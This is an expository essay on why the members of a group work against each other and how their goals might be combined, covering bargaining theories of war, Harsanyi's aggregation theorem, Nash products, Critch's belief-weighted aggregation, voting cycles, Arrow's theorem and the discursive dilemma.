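Two members' goals are *purely opposed* if any change that helps one hurts the other. They are *partly opposed* if the members disagree about some changes but some joint plan would help both. Two chess players who care only about winning have purely opposed goals. However long they play, they waste nothing in the sense of Pareto optimality, because no other result would be better for both.

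The departments competing for the room disagree about who should get it, but both want to spend less on lobbying, so their goals are only partly opposed. The controllers' goals are also only partly opposed if they are penalized for effort. If the low controller stopped pushing and the high one pushed with a force of 14.93, v would stay where it is and the pair would save about 985 units of effort.

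The two controllers rank every value of v between 10 and 20 in opposite orders, but they can still both prefer one plan to another, even if effort is free. Suppose each one's loss is the square of its error. If they toss a coin to choose between 10 and 20, each loses either 0 or 100, which is 50 on average. If they settle on 15, each loses 25 for certain. Both prefer settling on 15 to tossing the coin, so their goals are only partly opposed.

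Members' goals are purely opposed, even when there is risk, only if their utilities can be scaled to add up to the same number for every outcome. A group that tried to maximise this sum would be indifferent between all outcomes. It could prefer one outcome to another only by giving one member more weight, which means taking that member's side.

Such cases seem to be rare outside games. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that most "conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations". Even opposing armies usually share an interest in a shorter war.

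### Why rational parties don't settle

If fighting is costly, both sides should be able to gain by agreeing on the likely result and saving the cost. Fearon illustrates this with two players who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole amount. Fighting is worth

0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30

dollars to each, so any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better for both.

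More generally, suppose that state A would win a war with probability p, and that war would do A and B harm worth a and b, measured as fractions of what is at stake. If neither side likes risk for its own sake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b to war. This *bargaining range* exists because war harms both sides, so even a state that expects to gain from a war could do better by settling. Fearon argues that many familiar explanations of war fail because they leave out what stops the two sides from finding a settlement within the range. For example, the lack of a world government to prevent war doesn't explain why states would choose war over a settlement that both prefer.

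He gives three answers that could in principle work for rational states: private information, the inability to commit, and stakes that can't be divided.

#### Private information

If both players are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Rational players could hold such different views only if each knew something the other didn't. They could reveal what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal.

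Private information about costs can have the same effect, even if the players agree on their chances. Suppose A makes one demand, which B can accept or fight over. Fighting would cost A $5, and it would cost B either $5 or $20, with equal probability. Only B knows which. Each would win half the time, so B would accept $45 if its cost were low and $30 if it were high. A can demand $55 and be sure of getting it, or demand $70 and expect

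0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 45 = 57.5.

A demands $70, and they fight half the time. B wants to tell A that its cost is low, but A has no reason to believe this, because B would say the same if its cost were high.

Fearon gives July 1914 as an example of this problem. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austria using threats or force against Serbia. German leaders largely ignored such warnings because they expected Russia to make them whether or not it would fight. Three days before this warning, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

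In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies than Russia did. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and Japan would have weakened its attack by revealing its plan.

A state can make its warnings more believable by doing something that a less determined state would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its troops. This may also make war more likely.

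Powell thinks that private information is a poor explanation for some conflicts, such as long civil wars and the Second World War. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength and determination. In the standard models, two states that know everything about each other always settle, but Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

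#### Inability to commit

Sometimes both sides know that a good deal exists, but at least one would have a reason to break it. The gunslingers' problem arises between states when attacking first gives a large advantage. If whoever attacks first wins the $100 three times out of four, attacking first is worth $55 to each player. Peace is safe only if each player gets at least that much, and $100 is too little to give both of them $55. If the first attacker wins only 65% of the time, attacking first is worth $45, and any split that gives both players at least $45 is safe.

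Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about its value, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the advantage more likely makes other problems worse by leaving fewer safe agreements.

A shift in power can also prevent a deal. Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide $100 this year and another $100 next year. A war this year costs each of them $20 and gives the winner all the money for both years. The rising state would win a war 20% of the time this year and 90% of the time next year. Fighting now is worth

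0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140

dollars to the declining state and $20 to the rising one. Both would prefer a deal that gave the declining state $100 this year and $50 next year. But next year the rising state could fight for the second $100 and expect $70, so the most it can credibly promise to give up then is $30. The declining state can count on at most $130 from peace, so it fights. It does so because of the peace it would have to accept later, even if it has no fear that the rising state will attack.

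Powell shows that the same mechanism explains several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when the amount one side could get by fighting shifts by more than peace would save. In the example, the amount the rising state could get by fighting grows by $50, from $20 to $70, while peace would save only $40.

The mechanism can also work inside a state. Powell describes how shifts in power between domestic factions that can't commit to dividing their country's resources lead to war with another country. If each state were a single actor, there would be no war. A conflict between two superagents can therefore result from a conflict among the subagents of one of them.

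The furniture maker could have a similar problem without any violence. Suppose a new machine would make the whole firm richer but the joiners easier to replace. The joiners might oppose it even if the director promised them higher pay, because once the machine arrived they would have less power to hold the director to that promise.

#### Indivisible stakes

If only one prince can sit on a throne, there may be no compromise that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon accepts this explanation in principle but finds it less convincing than the other two. States can usually add money or other issues to a deal, and they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts between families. If states can't do the same, he thinks domestic politics is a more likely cause than the nature of what they are fighting over.

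Powell argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. A war over a throne gives each side some chance of winning, but both sides lose something by fighting. A lottery with the same chances would give them the same prospects without those losses. If the throne is worth $100, a coin toss is worth $50 to each claimant, while a war on Fearon's terms is worth $30. But the loser of the toss may reject the result and fight anyway. Powell's argument reduces Fearon's three answers to two, and it applies to any prize that two members can't share, including the spare room.

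#### When settling doesn't save the cost

Fearon's argument assumes that a settlement costs little to maintain, but peace can be expensive too. If each player must spend $25 on guards to protect an even split of the $100, peace is worth only $25 to each, and both would rather have the $30 from fighting. Powell describes such a mechanism, in which the long-term cost of deterring an attack exceeds the expected cost of trying to remove the threat. The lecture *The Causes of War* lists the costs of peace as a separate explanation for why rational actors fight.

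All these explanations apply only to parties that can bargain. The two controllers waste effort simply because neither can represent the other or offer it anything. For subagents this simple, we need to explain how they could stop working against each other.

### When rivalry is useful

Some conflict produces benefits, such as information, that a group would lose if it suppressed all rivalry. Suppose the spare room is worth £100 to sales but only £50 to the workshop, and the director doesn't know this. In Tullock's model, sales would spend about £22 on lobbying and the workshop about £11, so the director could see which department wanted the room more.

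Lobbying is an expensive way to decide who gets the room. Sales would win only two times out of three, and after paying for the lobbying, the departments together could expect to gain £50 from a room worth £100 to sales. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, sales would get the room and pay the firm £50, without anyone having to lobby.

That alternative requires someone who can collect the payment. States have no authority above them to do this, and Fearon points out that they may have to fight to prove their strength. A rising state might seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise, and a declining one might do so to show that it is still strong. The losses from fighting help make the proof believable, because a weaker state would be less willing to accept them.

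Rivalry can also preserve spare capacity. *The general form of a Society of Mind based on Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Humphrys's doctoral thesis, describes a mind as many learning agents that compete to control one body. Engineers would normally write one routine for lifting the left leg and let every part of the system use it. In Humphrys's design, two agents may each learn to lift the leg in their own way and store the skill separately.

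Each agent has a *W-value* for each situation, a number that sets how hard it competes for control. If an agent finds that it does better when another agent is in control, its W-value falls and it stops competing. If "brain damage" later removes the better agent, the weaker agent's W-value rises again and it takes over. The duplicate skill uses memory and learning time, but the two agents don't keep pushing against each other as the two controllers do.

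The same arrangement can protect against rare disasters. One careless agent can handle the main task while several specialists watch for particular dangers. The specialists usually stay quiet, but raise their W-values to block the main agent when it nears a danger it may not be able to sense.

Humphrys presents this as a sketch of how his methods might scale up. It shows how rivalry could be useful in large systems but doesn't establish that it is. He also notes that a specialist in exploring may be too weak to win control by itself, so a stronger agent then has to explore with its own cruder skill. He suggests letting the stronger agent compete on the specialist's behalf and hand over control if it wins. But if two agents each decide that the other knows best, they could pass control back and forth forever without doing anything. One way to prevent this is to restrict which agents can call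 on which others, so that a chain of requests never returns to the agent that started it.

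## Whether members' goals can be added into one goal

Members could stop working against each other if they all served one shared goal. The simplest way to build such a goal is to add up the members' utilities, perhaps counting some more than others. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) argues that under a few plausible conditions a group's goal has to be a sum of this kind.

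### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes, and it assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Each member maximises expected utility, and so does the group. The group must also be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, a condition that economists call *Pareto indifference*. The group's utility for an outcome x then has to take the form

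W(x) = a₁ × U₁(x) + … + aₙ × Uₙ(x) + b.

Here Uᵢ(x) is member i's utility, aᵢ is that member's weight, and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

To see why, suppose the furniture maker is comparing four plans. We know how much each department values them, and how much the firm values three of them:

| | Sales | Workshop | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Export drive | 1 | 0 | 3 |
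| Longer production runs | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| New catalogue | 0.5 | 0.25 | ? |

Consider a lottery with a 50% chance of the export drive, a 25% chance of longer runs and a 25% chance of no change. Its expected utility is 0.5 for sales and 0.25 for the workshop, the same as the catalogue's. Both departments are indifferent between the lottery and the catalogue, so the firm must be too. The firm values the lottery at

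0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 2,

so it must also value the catalogue at 2, which is three times sales's utility plus twice the workshop's.

The method also works for plans that score higher than these. Suppose a plan is worth 1 to both departments. An even chance of that plan or no change is then worth 0.5 to each department, the same as an even chance of the export drive or longer runs. The firm values the second lottery at 2.5, so it must value the first at 2.5 too. The plan must therefore be worth 5 to the firm, which is again 3 × 1 + 2 × 1.

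In general, Pareto indifference makes the firm's utility depend only on its members' utilities. When we mix two lotteries, the members' expected utilities and the firm's all mix in the same proportions, so the firm's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant. Harsanyi's own proof was incomplete, but *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) cites several rigorous ones.

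A firm that wanted to make both departments as miserable as possible would satisfy Pareto indifference, with a weight of −1 for each, because it would be indifferent whenever both departments were. Adding *strong Pareto* excludes such firms. It requires the group to prefer one lottery to another if at least one member prefers it and no member prefers the other. All the weights can then be positive, but they don't have to be, because different weights sometimes describe the same goal. If two joiners have identical utilities, weights of 3 and −1 give the same total as weights of 1 and 1.

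### Choosing the weights

The theorem doesn't determine how much each member should count. A firm that gives sales a weight of 3 and the workshop a weight of 2 meets all the conditions, but so does one that gives them weights of 1 and 100.

The weights are also hard to interpret, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. If we multiply all of sales's utilities by ten, sales makes the same choices, and we can divide its weight by ten to keep the firm's choices the same too. A weight of 3 against 2 therefore doesn't mean that the firm favours sales. To tell whether two members count equally, we need a way to compare their units.

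One option is to rescale each member's utilities from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) lists several economists who arrived at versions of this rule. The rule treats members equally in one sense, but it can give odd results. If one member could lose his job and another could lose only a comfortable chair, it counts both losses equally.

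Harsanyi also proposed an argument in which an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member, with that member's preferences. The observer's expected utility is the average of the members' utilities, so everyone gets the same weight. But the observer still has to compare life as one member with life as another. Mongin and Pivato point out that nobody today could take on all of Cleopatra's preferences. They also describe a problem of "many impartial observers", in which observers who may choose their own probabilities of being each person will arrive at different weights.

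Another dispute is whether the sum measures anything that matters morally. The economist Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi's claim that his theorem supports utilitarianism, because its utilities come from choices between lotteries. If three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for a person, we know only that the person is indifferent between the second and an even chance of the other two, not that the first is twice as good for them as the second. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what goals to give an AI, uses the same distinction to defend the sum, arguing that our intuitions about sharing good things fairly may not apply to sharing utility.

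### Ten cakes

Richard Ngo objects that a sum is too inflexible to be what members would agree on. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to divide, and each cake is worth 1 to whoever gets it, however many they already have. If Alice gets c cakes, the group's utility is

a × c + b × (10 − c),

where a is Alice's weight and b is Bob's. If a is larger than b, moving a cake from Bob to Alice always raises the total, so she gets all ten. If b is larger, Bob gets all ten. Their goals are purely opposed, so with equal weights the group doesn't care which division it chooses.

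Neither Alice nor Bob has much reason to join a group that will give the other everything. If the group weights their goals equally, it could give each of them five cakes, but it would have no reason to keep to that division. If a baker offered a penny for every cake that went to Alice, and the group valued the pennies at all, it would give her all ten.

Tossing a coin for the cakes doesn't solve the problem either. An expected-utility maximiser values the toss at the average of its two results, so it can be willing to toss, but it can't strictly prefer tossing to both "Alice gets everything" and "Bob gets everything".

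The problem is less severe when members value each extra piece of cake less than the last. In an example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob share a single cake, and each values half of it at 20 and all of it at 30. If their weights add up to 1, splitting the cake scores 20, and giving it all to Alice scores 30 times her weight. The group therefore splits the cake as long as neither weight is above 2/3. A small bribe can change the group's choice only if one of the weights is close to that limit.

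Critch and Russell also give a geometric reason why sums are hard to avoid. We can plot each of the group's policies as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. If the group can choose between policies by lottery, the points fill a shape without dents or holes. A Pareto-optimal policy is on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives a pair of weights. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities.

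With the ten cakes, the edge is a straight line from "all to Alice" to "all to Bob", so a line with the right slope touches all of it at once. Five cakes each maximises a sum, as the result requires, but every other division maximises the same sum. The group therefore needs something besides the sum to choose a division.

### Diamond's objection

Ngo's complaint about the coin toss has a precedent in economics. Peter Diamond, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's paper, objected to applying the independence axiom to groups. In his example, a government has one indivisible item, and two identical people want it. The government can give the item to A, or it can toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

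Suppose a government must give an item to one of two identical people, A and B. Since they are identical, it is indifferent between "A gets it" and "B gets it". If we mix each option with "A gets it" at even odds, the first mixture gives the item to A for certain, and the second is a fair coin toss between A and B. Independence requires the government to be indifferent between these mixtures too, so it can't prefer the toss. Many people would prefer the toss, because only the toss gives B a chance.

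Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a rule of rational choice binding individuals also binds society. Independence looks reasonable here if we consider only the result, since exactly one person gets the item either way. According to Epstein and Segal, he also argued that if artificial lotteries had moral value, we would have to accept some very counterintuitive policies. They call his arguments cogent but reject his conclusion.

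A group that values the toss for its own sake has trouble acting on the result. If the coin comes up for A, but the group always prefers a toss to giving A the item outright, it will keep tossing and never hand over the item. To stop, it has to take into account that B has already had a chance.

A group that meets Harsanyi's conditions can value fairness only if at least one of its members does. Suppose we try to save independence by treating "A wins a fair toss" and "A gets the item without a toss" as different outcomes. If both people care only about who gets the item, each is indifferent between these outcomes, so Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent too.

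Epstein and Segal drop independence for the group but keep it for the members. When the group is indifferent between two options but its members disagree about which is better, it must prefer an even lottery between the two options to either option alone. When the group is indifferent between two options, it must also be indifferent between a lottery that gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 and one that reverses those probabilities. With strong Pareto and a technical condition, the group then has to maximise a *quadratic* function of its members' expected utilities. Such a function can include squares and products of two members' utilities, as well as the utilities themselves.

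### Multiplying instead of adding

For two members, the simplest function of this kind is the product of their expected utilities. In 1950, John Nash proposed solving bargaining problems by maximising a product, with each person's utility measured as a gain over what that person would get without an agreement. Garrabrant, who developed Cartesian frames, builds on the same idea in what he calls *geometric rationality*. In the simplest version, a group maximises the geometric average of its members' expected utilities, which ranks options in the same order as the product. The logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities instead of expected utilities.

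If Alice and Bob would get no cakes without an agreement, the two rules score their options as follows:

| | Alice expects | Bob expects | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten to Alice | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Eight to Alice, two to Bob | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Five each | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Coin toss for all ten | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

The product is highest when they get five each. It is also higher for the coin toss than for either of its possible results, which breaks independence. This happens because we work out what each person expects from the toss before multiplying. If we multiplied first, each result would score 0, and so would the toss.

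The product can also give members different amounts of influence. If we raise Alice's expected utility to the power of 0.7 and Bob's to the power of 0.3 before multiplying, the best division gives Alice seven cakes and Bob three. A weighted sum would give Alice all ten even if her weight were only slightly larger than Bob's.

Multiplying also removes the need to compare units. If we multiply all of Alice's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger and their order stays the same. But the order does depend on where we set zero, which doesn't matter for a sum. Suppose Alice could get four cakes without an agreement and Bob could get none. If Alice gets c of the ten cakes, the product of their gains is (c − 4) × (10 − c), which is highest when she gets seven. If she could get four cakes only by threatening Bob, the rule would reward her for being able to make the threat.

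The product of three members' utilities no longer meets Epstein and Segal's conditions. Suppose one plan gives the members utilities of 1, 1 and 4, and another gives them 2, 2 and 1. Both products are 4. A lottery that picks the first plan one time in three scores

5/3 × 5/3 × 2 = 5.56,

while one that picks it two times in three scores

4/3 × 4/3 × 3 = 5.33.

Epstein and Segal would require these scores to be equal. So someone who thinks groups should value fair lotteries still has to choose among several rules.

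### The cost of breaking independence

Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. The following utilities fit the story:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
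| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 80% California (2 and 10), otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| 80% California (2 and 10), otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

If California isn't an option, Alice and Bob prefer Boston to Atlanta. But if there is an 80% chance that they will move to California, they prefer Atlanta as the alternative. Bob's expected utility is then already so high that another unit for him raises the product of their expected utilities by only about 12%, while another unit for Alice raises it by almost half. An equally weighted sum of their utilities would favour Boston in both cases.

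The couple's preferences could cost them money. Suppose their plan is to move to California if they can and to Boston otherwise. They would pay a small fee to replace Boston with Atlanta, since that raises the product from 17.2 to 18.04. If Bob then doesn't get the job, the couple compares only Atlanta and Boston, and pays another fee to switch back to Boston. They would have ended up in Boston without paying either fee.

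The essay *On The Independence Axiom* traces the strongest form of this argument to the economist Peter Hammond. In 1988, he showed that agents must satisfy independence if they always carry out their plans and, at every stage, consider only what can still happen. The couple who paid twice considered only what could still happen, but they dropped their plan when Bob didn't get the job. An agent can violate independence without losing money in this way if it carries out its plans and also considers what can no longer happen.

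The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed *resolute choice*, in which an agent picks the best overall plan and then sticks to it. A resolute couple moves to Atlanta if the job falls through, even though Boston would then score higher. They still count the chance Bob had of moving to California, because Atlanta was Alice's share of a plan that greatly favoured him. In *sophisticated choice*, an agent instead predicts what it will want later. A sophisticated couple knows that they would move to Boston if Bob didn't get the job, so they don't pay to replace that plan. They avoid the fees but end up with a score of 17.2.

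With resolute choice, the couple still acts exactly like an expected-utility maximiser once they have made their plan. By Critch and Russell's geometric result, the plan must also maximise some weighted sum, and weights of about 0.79 for Alice and 0.21 for Bob work. With these weights, California scores 3.7, Atlanta 2.6 and Boston 2.2. Someone could detect the violation of independence only by comparing this plan with the one the couple would have made without the job in California.

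A couple, though, can be resolute only if both people keep the deal. When the job falls through, Bob wants Boston and has a reason to break the deal. If he could easily compensate Alice for moving there, both might prefer that to Atlanta, so Garrabrant assumes that he can't.

### When members have different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, as people do when they bet on a fair roulette wheel. Members of real groups often disagree about how likely an outcome is. If a group averages its members' probabilities to get its beliefs, and averages their utilities to get its goal, it can end up rejecting a plan that every member wants.

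Suppose sales thinks there is a 90% chance that a builder will put up a new housing estate next year, and the workshop thinks there is a 10% chance. Under a proposed reorganisation, sales would gain 10 and the workshop would lose 12 if the builder goes ahead. Otherwise, sales would lose 12 and the workshop would gain 10. Each department expects to gain

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8,

so both want to reorganise. But with equal weights, the firm sees that one department will gain 10 and the other will lose 12 whatever happens. It rejects the plan, and no change to its forecast would alter that.

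The conflict goes deeper than the choice of averages. Suppose the firm wants a Pareto-optimal plan, with each department's expected utility based on that department's own beliefs. It then has to maximise a weighted sum of these expected utilities. If the departments start with equal weights, an outcome x in a year when the builder goes ahead contributes

0.5 × 0.9 × U₁(x) + 0.5 × 0.1 × U₂(x),

where U₁ is sales's utility and U₂ is the workshop's. Sales counts nine times as much as the workshop. In a year when the builder doesn't go ahead, the workshop counts nine times as much as sales. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser has one utility function for outcomes, so it can't change how much the departments count just because of the builder. If their goals differ, the firm can avoid this only by making their beliefs agree or by giving one of them no weight.

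Mongin and Pivato describe this as a clash between two ways for a group to respect unanimity. It can respect what its members all want before they know what will happen (*ex ante*) or what they all want afterwards (*ex post*). It can do both if its members assign the same probabilities, but generally not if their probabilities differ, in which case it has to choose one approach or find a compromise. Economists normally allow people to have different probabilities, so Mongin and Pivato think this problem threatens any use of Harsanyi's theorem, including uses unrelated to utilitarianism.

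The firm has a good case for rejecting the reorganisation. The departments agree on it only because they disagree about the builder, and their forecasts can't both be accurate. An owner who cared about both departments equally would know that the plan leaves them worse off in total. But departments that are free to leave the firm might do so if it blocks a deal they both want.

### Giving more weight to better forecasters

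In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what a group must do over time if it takes the ex ante approach. He considered two owners who build a machine to act for them, but the result would apply equally to a company with two shareholders.

Critch and Russell return to the single cake, which Alice and Bob each value at 20 for half and 30 for all of it. This time they haven't seen the cake yet. Alice is 90% sure it will be red and 10% sure it will be green, and Bob believes the reverse. Neither cares about the colour. If they agree to split the cake, each gets 20. If they agree that Alice will get all of it if it is red and Bob will get all of it if it is green, each expects

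0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Both prefer this agreement, which amounts to a bet on the colour. They cannot both expect 27 from a group with fixed weights. If neither weight is above 2/3, splitting the cake is always among the group's best options. If one person's weight is above 2/3, that person always gets everything. If one weight is exactly 2/3, the group could use the colour to break the tie, but one of them would expect no more than 20.

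Under Critch's theorem, the group has to multiply each member's weight, after each observation, by the probability that the member gave to what happened. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so we can divide both by their total, 0.5, to get 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the cake to Alice now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. If the cake is green, Bob's weight becomes 0.9 and he gets the cake.

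The group doesn't always turn a disagreement into a bet. If Alice's forecast for red were 0.6 and Bob's were 0.4, their weights after a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4. Both weights are below 2/3, so the group would still split the cake. Alice and Bob would both prefer this, since a bet would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them.

Over time, the weights can become very unequal. If Alice and Bob make the same forecasts about a second event and she is right again, her weight rises to about 0.988. If Bob is right the second time, both weights return to 0.5. A member who gives an event no chance permanently loses all influence if it happens. Members gain influence for accurate forecasts even if their goals have nothing to do with the events they forecast.

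The calculation is the same as Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating the probabilities of rival hypotheses. Critch proves his theorem by imagining a hidden coin. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the group should serve her, and if it lands tails, the same is true of Bob. The starting weights are the probabilities of heads and tails. A red cake is evidence for heads, so a group that acts as if the coin existed gives Alice more weight after seeing one.

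The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she would do better to learn from him than to bet against him. The theorem doesn't set the starting weights. A group that serves only Alice can be Pareto optimal, but Bob wouldn't join it if he could do better alone. Critch leaves the starting weights to bargaining, along with how to get members to report their beliefs honestly.

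### Whether a group with shifting weights is one agent

Critch's group has a consistent policy, and its preferences over complete policies satisfy independence, unlike those of Garrabrant's couple. The proof describes a single agent that would make the same choices. This agent has ordinary probabilities, including for how the hidden coin landed, and a utility function that depends on the result. An observer could therefore predict everything the group does from one set of beliefs and preferences.

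Those preferences are strange, however, because the group acts as if a red cake were a reason to feed Alice, although neither member cares about the colour. Normally, we can state what an agent wants without mentioning what it expects, but we can't do so for this group because the members' forecasts determine whose goal it will serve. The group is a coherent agent if we allow preferences that depend on evidence in this way, but it has no fixed ranking of who should get cake.

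Critch acknowledges that people usually regard mixing facts with values like this as a mistake, but he suggests that they may have experienced it themselves. If a person's mind combined several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and goals, new evidence could shift the person's priorities from one outlook to another. This might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

Suppose the sales department has forecast demand well for several years, and the furniture maker now puts most of its money into exports. A rival may conclude that the firm has come to care more about exports than about long production runs. If the sales department's forecasts then start to fail, the firm will shift back towards the workshop. A rival who knew only the firm's recent choices would not expect this, but one who also knew what each department had forecast could predict both changes.

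## Groups that decide by vote or veto

A group has to know how strongly each member wants each outcome before it can add or multiply their goals. Most groups use less information and either count votes or let any member block a change. With either method, the group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose the furniture maker can afford only one of three things: a showroom, a saw or a van. Its three directors rank them as follows:

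| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | showroom | saw | van |
| Ed | saw | van | showroom |
| Fay | van | showroom | saw |

Dora and Fay prefer the showroom to the saw, Dora and Ed prefer the saw to the van, and Ed and Fay prefer the van to the showroom. So the majority's preferences go in a circle, although no single director's do. Economists call this Condorcet's paradox, after the French mathematician who described it in the eighteenth century.

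A dealer can make money from the cycle. Suppose the firm has the showroom, and each director would pay more than £100 to move up one place in their own ranking. The dealer offers the van for the showroom plus £100, and Ed and Fay vote to accept. He then offers the saw for the van plus £100, and Dora and Ed accept. Finally, he offers the showroom for the saw plus £100, and Dora and Fay accept. The firm now has the same showroom it started with and has paid the dealer £300.

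Directors who know about all three offers can avoid this, because they can see that taking the saw will leave them with the showroom and £300 less. Ed and Fay would rather keep the van, so the firm stops after the first trade. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) sets a harder test for such arguments. The agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

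The directors fail that test too. Suppose the dealer announces that he will offer the saw for the showroom and, if they refuse, the van for the showroom. He will make neither offer if they first pay him £100. If he offered the van, Ed and Fay would vote for it. Refusing the saw therefore means getting the van, so Dora and Ed would vote for the saw. Refusing to pay means getting the saw, so Dora and Fay vote to pay. The firm spends £100 to keep a showroom it could have kept if the directors had voted no each time.

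Cycles need an unusual pattern of disagreement. If each director were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle. The economist Duncan Black found that cycles can't occur if the options can be arranged in a line so that each member likes them less the further they are from that member's favourite, as might happen with three sizes of showroom. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no such arrangement exists for Condorcet's paradox. The middle option in such a line is never anyone's last choice, but each of the firm's three options is some director's last choice.

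### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could do better than majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes the conditions he set:

- *Social ordering*: the group always ends up with a ranking of the options, never a cycle.
- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any coherent rankings the members might have.
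- *Weak Pareto*: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more members ranks three or more options. Majority voting meets the last four but can produce cycles. Letting Dora decide everything always produces a ranking but makes her a dictator.

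A points system avoids both problems but violates independence. Suppose each director gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. In the original table, every option scores 3. If Ed then moves the van to last place, the showroom scores 4, the saw 3 and the van 2. The firm now prefers the showroom to the saw, although no director has changed their mind about those two.

Harsanyi's weighted sum is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it uses the strength of the members' preferences as well as their order. A group that can compare those strengths can avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but a group that knows only its members' rankings has to give up one of his conditions. If it gives up social ordering, it isn't coherent.

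### Majorities that contradict each other

Groups also have to form beliefs, and voting can make these inconsistent too. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
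| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but majorities accept each of the two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*.

They prove that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They require a group's judgments to be complete, consistent and deductively closed. In other words, the group takes a position on every question, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted. They also set three conditions for the voting rule:

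- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any judgments the members might have, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a question depends only on its members' judgments on that question, and in the same way for every question.

No rule can meet all these requirements when the questions are connected as they are in the court. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters counts, and that the same numbers are enough for every proposition. With the three judges, "valid", "breach" and "not liable" each have two supporters. If two are enough, the court accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two aren't enough, the court rejects "not liable", so it has to accept "liable". But "liable" implies "valid", which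 the court has rejected because it also has only two supporters.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements, for example by letting one member decide, which violates anonymity. It can also try to bring its members' views closer together. Majority voting works for an odd number of members if they can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The middle member is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments are as consistent as that member's.

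A group can also give up completeness and accept only what a large majority supports. For k questions, it avoids contradictions if it requires more than (k − 1)/k of its members to agree. With three questions, this means more than two thirds, so the court would need all three judges to agree. It would then reach no judgment on any of the questions. List and Pettit think most groups with such a rule could get nothing done.

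They find giving up systematicity a promising remedy when members can agree on which questions come first. The group votes only on the premises and accepts whatever follows. The court then finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree.

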